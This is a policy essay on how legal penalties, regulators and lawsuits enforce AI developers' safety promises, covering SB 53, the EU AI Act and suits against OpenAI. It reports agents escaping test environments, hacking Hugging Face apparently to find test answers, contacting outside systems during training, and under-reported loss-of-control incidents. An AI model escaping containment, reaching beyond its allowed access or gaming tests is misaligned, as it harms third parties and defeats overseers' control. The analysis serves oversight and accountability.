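Customers can attach a penalty to a promise by writing the promise into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own safety framework, and reserve the right to cancel if the developer doesn't. Ordinary users have less power, because they seldom learn of a breach and may have no equally good product to switch to. Investors can sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them, but when companies missed their climate targets, their share prices did not measurably fall.

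A group can punish a member that breaks its promises by expelling it, provided membership is worth having and the group is willing to act. The UN Global Compact removes companies that fail to report. Responsible Care's association could expel members but didn't. The Joint Commitment's four points contain no penalty, so a company could break all four and remain a signatory. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits how far companies in an industry may punish one another.

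Under consumer-protection law, a company may be free to say nothing about its safeguards, but if it describes them to the public, the description must not mislead. This doesn't require a special law on AI. According to *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, the state's existing consumer-protection law covers companies that develop, sell or use AI.

Whether this law covers a broken promise depends largely on how the promise is worded. "We test our models in an isolated environment" is false whenever the environment isn't isolated. "We will test our models in an isolated environment" is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely intend to do something and then fail to do it. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Vague promises are therefore hard to enforce in court for much the same reason that they are hard to audit.

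A regulator can also turn promises into a binding agreement when a company needs its approval. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that California's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for security commitments. These included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Such an agreement gives a state much more to enforce than a pledge does, but the opportunity seldom arises.

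### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

A statute can make breaking a safety framework an offence in itself, so that nobody has to prove that the company deceived its customers. California, New York and the European Union have all legislated on frontier AI:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
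| Main duties for the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; don't mislead anyone about compliance; report serious incidents | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
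| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU law comes with a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and carry out a safety framework. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

Under the deterrence formula, California's $1 million fine could not make a purely cost-minded company keep the $20 million promise from the earlier example, even if detection were certain, unless the state could prove more than 20 violations. California's law therefore probably relies more on embarrassment and legal costs than on the fine. In Europe, a company with yearly sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which would make a €20 million promise worth keeping once the chance of the full fine passed about 3%, though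 regulators may well impose less than the maximum.

SB 53 also leaves the contents of the framework largely to the company, which can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as setting a low floor, requiring companies to adopt a plan of their choice and not violate it or lie about it.

Johnston accused OpenAI of falling below that floor. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model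 without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, so it had tested for it indirectly, and its staff and Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the model lacked it.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of how well models work independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The second point is hard to dispute, because OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report that came out with the model, and that reading was the one that let the release go ahead.

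California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court would have to decide what the clause meant and then whether indirect tests were good enough. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework therefore depends on the company having written a clear one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could find and exploit software flaws. An agent got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the test's answers. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer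 content the agents reached was five datasets whose names suggested a link to such tests.

OpenAI had described the environment as isolated. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company that it had failed to confirm the environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The suit also covers incidents involving Australian government websites, the software library RubyGems and OpenAI's own research systems. One of them happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. If the account is right, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but its response failed because nothing stopped the run automatically, and it went on for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

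Only one of California's two legal claims depends on what OpenAI had told the public. In that claim, made under the state's Unfair Competition Law, California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. California comes close to alleging a broken promise, but the legal wrong is misleading people.

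The other claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California could have brought this claim even if OpenAI had promised nothing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

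Press reports of the suit don't mention SB 53. To sue under that law, the state would have to identify a part of its framework that OpenAI violated, or a misleading statement the company made about its compliance. The older laws let the state challenge a wider range of conduct.

OpenAI has publicly argued that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company also says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The first argument has some force against the nuisance claim, since a court may want to know what a careful developer would have done. It does little to answer the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that it oversaw its tests constantly and it didn't, the statement was false regardless of other companies' failures. OpenAI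 has also admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The number of incidents is also in dispute. California says OpenAI publicly reported losing control of agents 27 times during testing, but told investigators it had happened more than 80 times. Most of the 80 may have been minor, and not all were cyberattacks. But the gap illustrates how much a public record can leave out when the company decides what goes into it. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety.

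The possible penalty in California's suit against OpenAI is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each person who relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million such people, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could hurt the company more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

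### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the Joint Commitment's signing ceremony the day before. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so neither the attack nor the Joint Commitment can have started the inquiry.

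In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and for harm to consumers. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking a promise, or of anything else. The documents could let it compare what each company told the public with what its staff knew, which would be a more searching check than any outside scorer has managed.

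Neither company immediately commented when the inquiry became public, and without a formal accusation they have had little to answer. Ferguson argues that AI systems are tools and that companies should be liable for the harm their products cause, which suggests he would be unlikely to accept a developer's defence that an agent acted on its own.

Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. The task force agreed deadlines with the signatories of the Joint Commitment. His membership could help the FTC find out whether the companies keep their commitment, but it could also make the agency reluctant to expose breaches of an agreement that its chair helped to launch.

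### The planned European investigations

In early December 2026 the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

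The suspected breach is of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit serious risks. Bloomberg's sources say the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Anthropic is involved because its own models carried out break-ins during tests. The Commission also asked whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

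Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code of Practice, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* points out. Their legal duty comes from the Act, but the Commission can also compare their conduct with the commitments they chose to make by signing.

The companies had not publicly set out a defence, but some lawyers have suggested they could argue that the Act covers models on the market and exempts those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during the test but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law would not cover a developer with a badly sealed test environment until something escaped. Regulators could not require the developer to seal it better beforehand, but the developer would still have a reason to do so.

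Both companies can also point out that they told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, as officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This would be a reasonable ground for a smaller fine, but not a defence to a charge of poor risk assessment.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise, its lawyers may advise it not to make one. This is a serious objection to legal penalties, because outsiders learn a good deal from what companies volunteer.

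Suppose a public promise brings a company $5 million in goodwill, and a breach has a 50% chance of coming to light and costing $100 million. Three companies are considering the promise:

- The first intends to keep it and has a 4% chance of slipping up. Its expected loss is 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = $2 million, so it makes the promise.
- The second has no intention of keeping it. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it stays silent.
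- The third is sincere, but would find the promise hard to keep and has a 20% chance of failing. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it stays silent too.

Without liability, all three companies would make the promise and the public couldn't tell them apart. Liability removes the empty promise, which is a gain, but also discourages the third company from attempting something difficult. The objection is right that companies would promise less, but some of the missing promises would have been worthless.

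AI developers' actions so far don't settle the matter. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and it keeps its legal obligations in a separate document from its voluntary policy. Both facts fit the objection, but the company gave other reasons for dropping the promise, and some of them were persuasive. But PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive practices, among other things. OpenAI still signed the Joint Commitment in September, so the suit evidently didn't deter it from making promises, although signing a single loosely worded page carried little risk.

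The risk of liability can even encourage companies to make promises. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company accused of causing environmental damage could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. An AI developer might sign a pledge for the same reason. A court that gives a company credit for signing ought to ask for evidence that it kept the pledge.

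Lawmakers can limit how much the threat of penalties discourages ambitious promises. They can require every large developer to publish a framework, as California's SB 53 does, so that companies can't respond by publishing nothing. They can also punish false statements about a company's current practices more severely than failures to reach a difficult goal. SB 53 partly does this by protecting statements about risk and compliance that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But it also penalises a company for failing to follow its framework, so a cautious company still has a reason to write a modest one.

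How courts and regulators treat companies that report their own breaches may matter more. California's suit draws partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, which could discourage other developers from disclosing theirs. Courts and regulators could preserve the incentive to disclose by copying the Environmental Protection Agency's leniency policy. In OpenAI's case, they would treat the 27 incidents it had made public more leniently than the 50 or more it had not disclosed.
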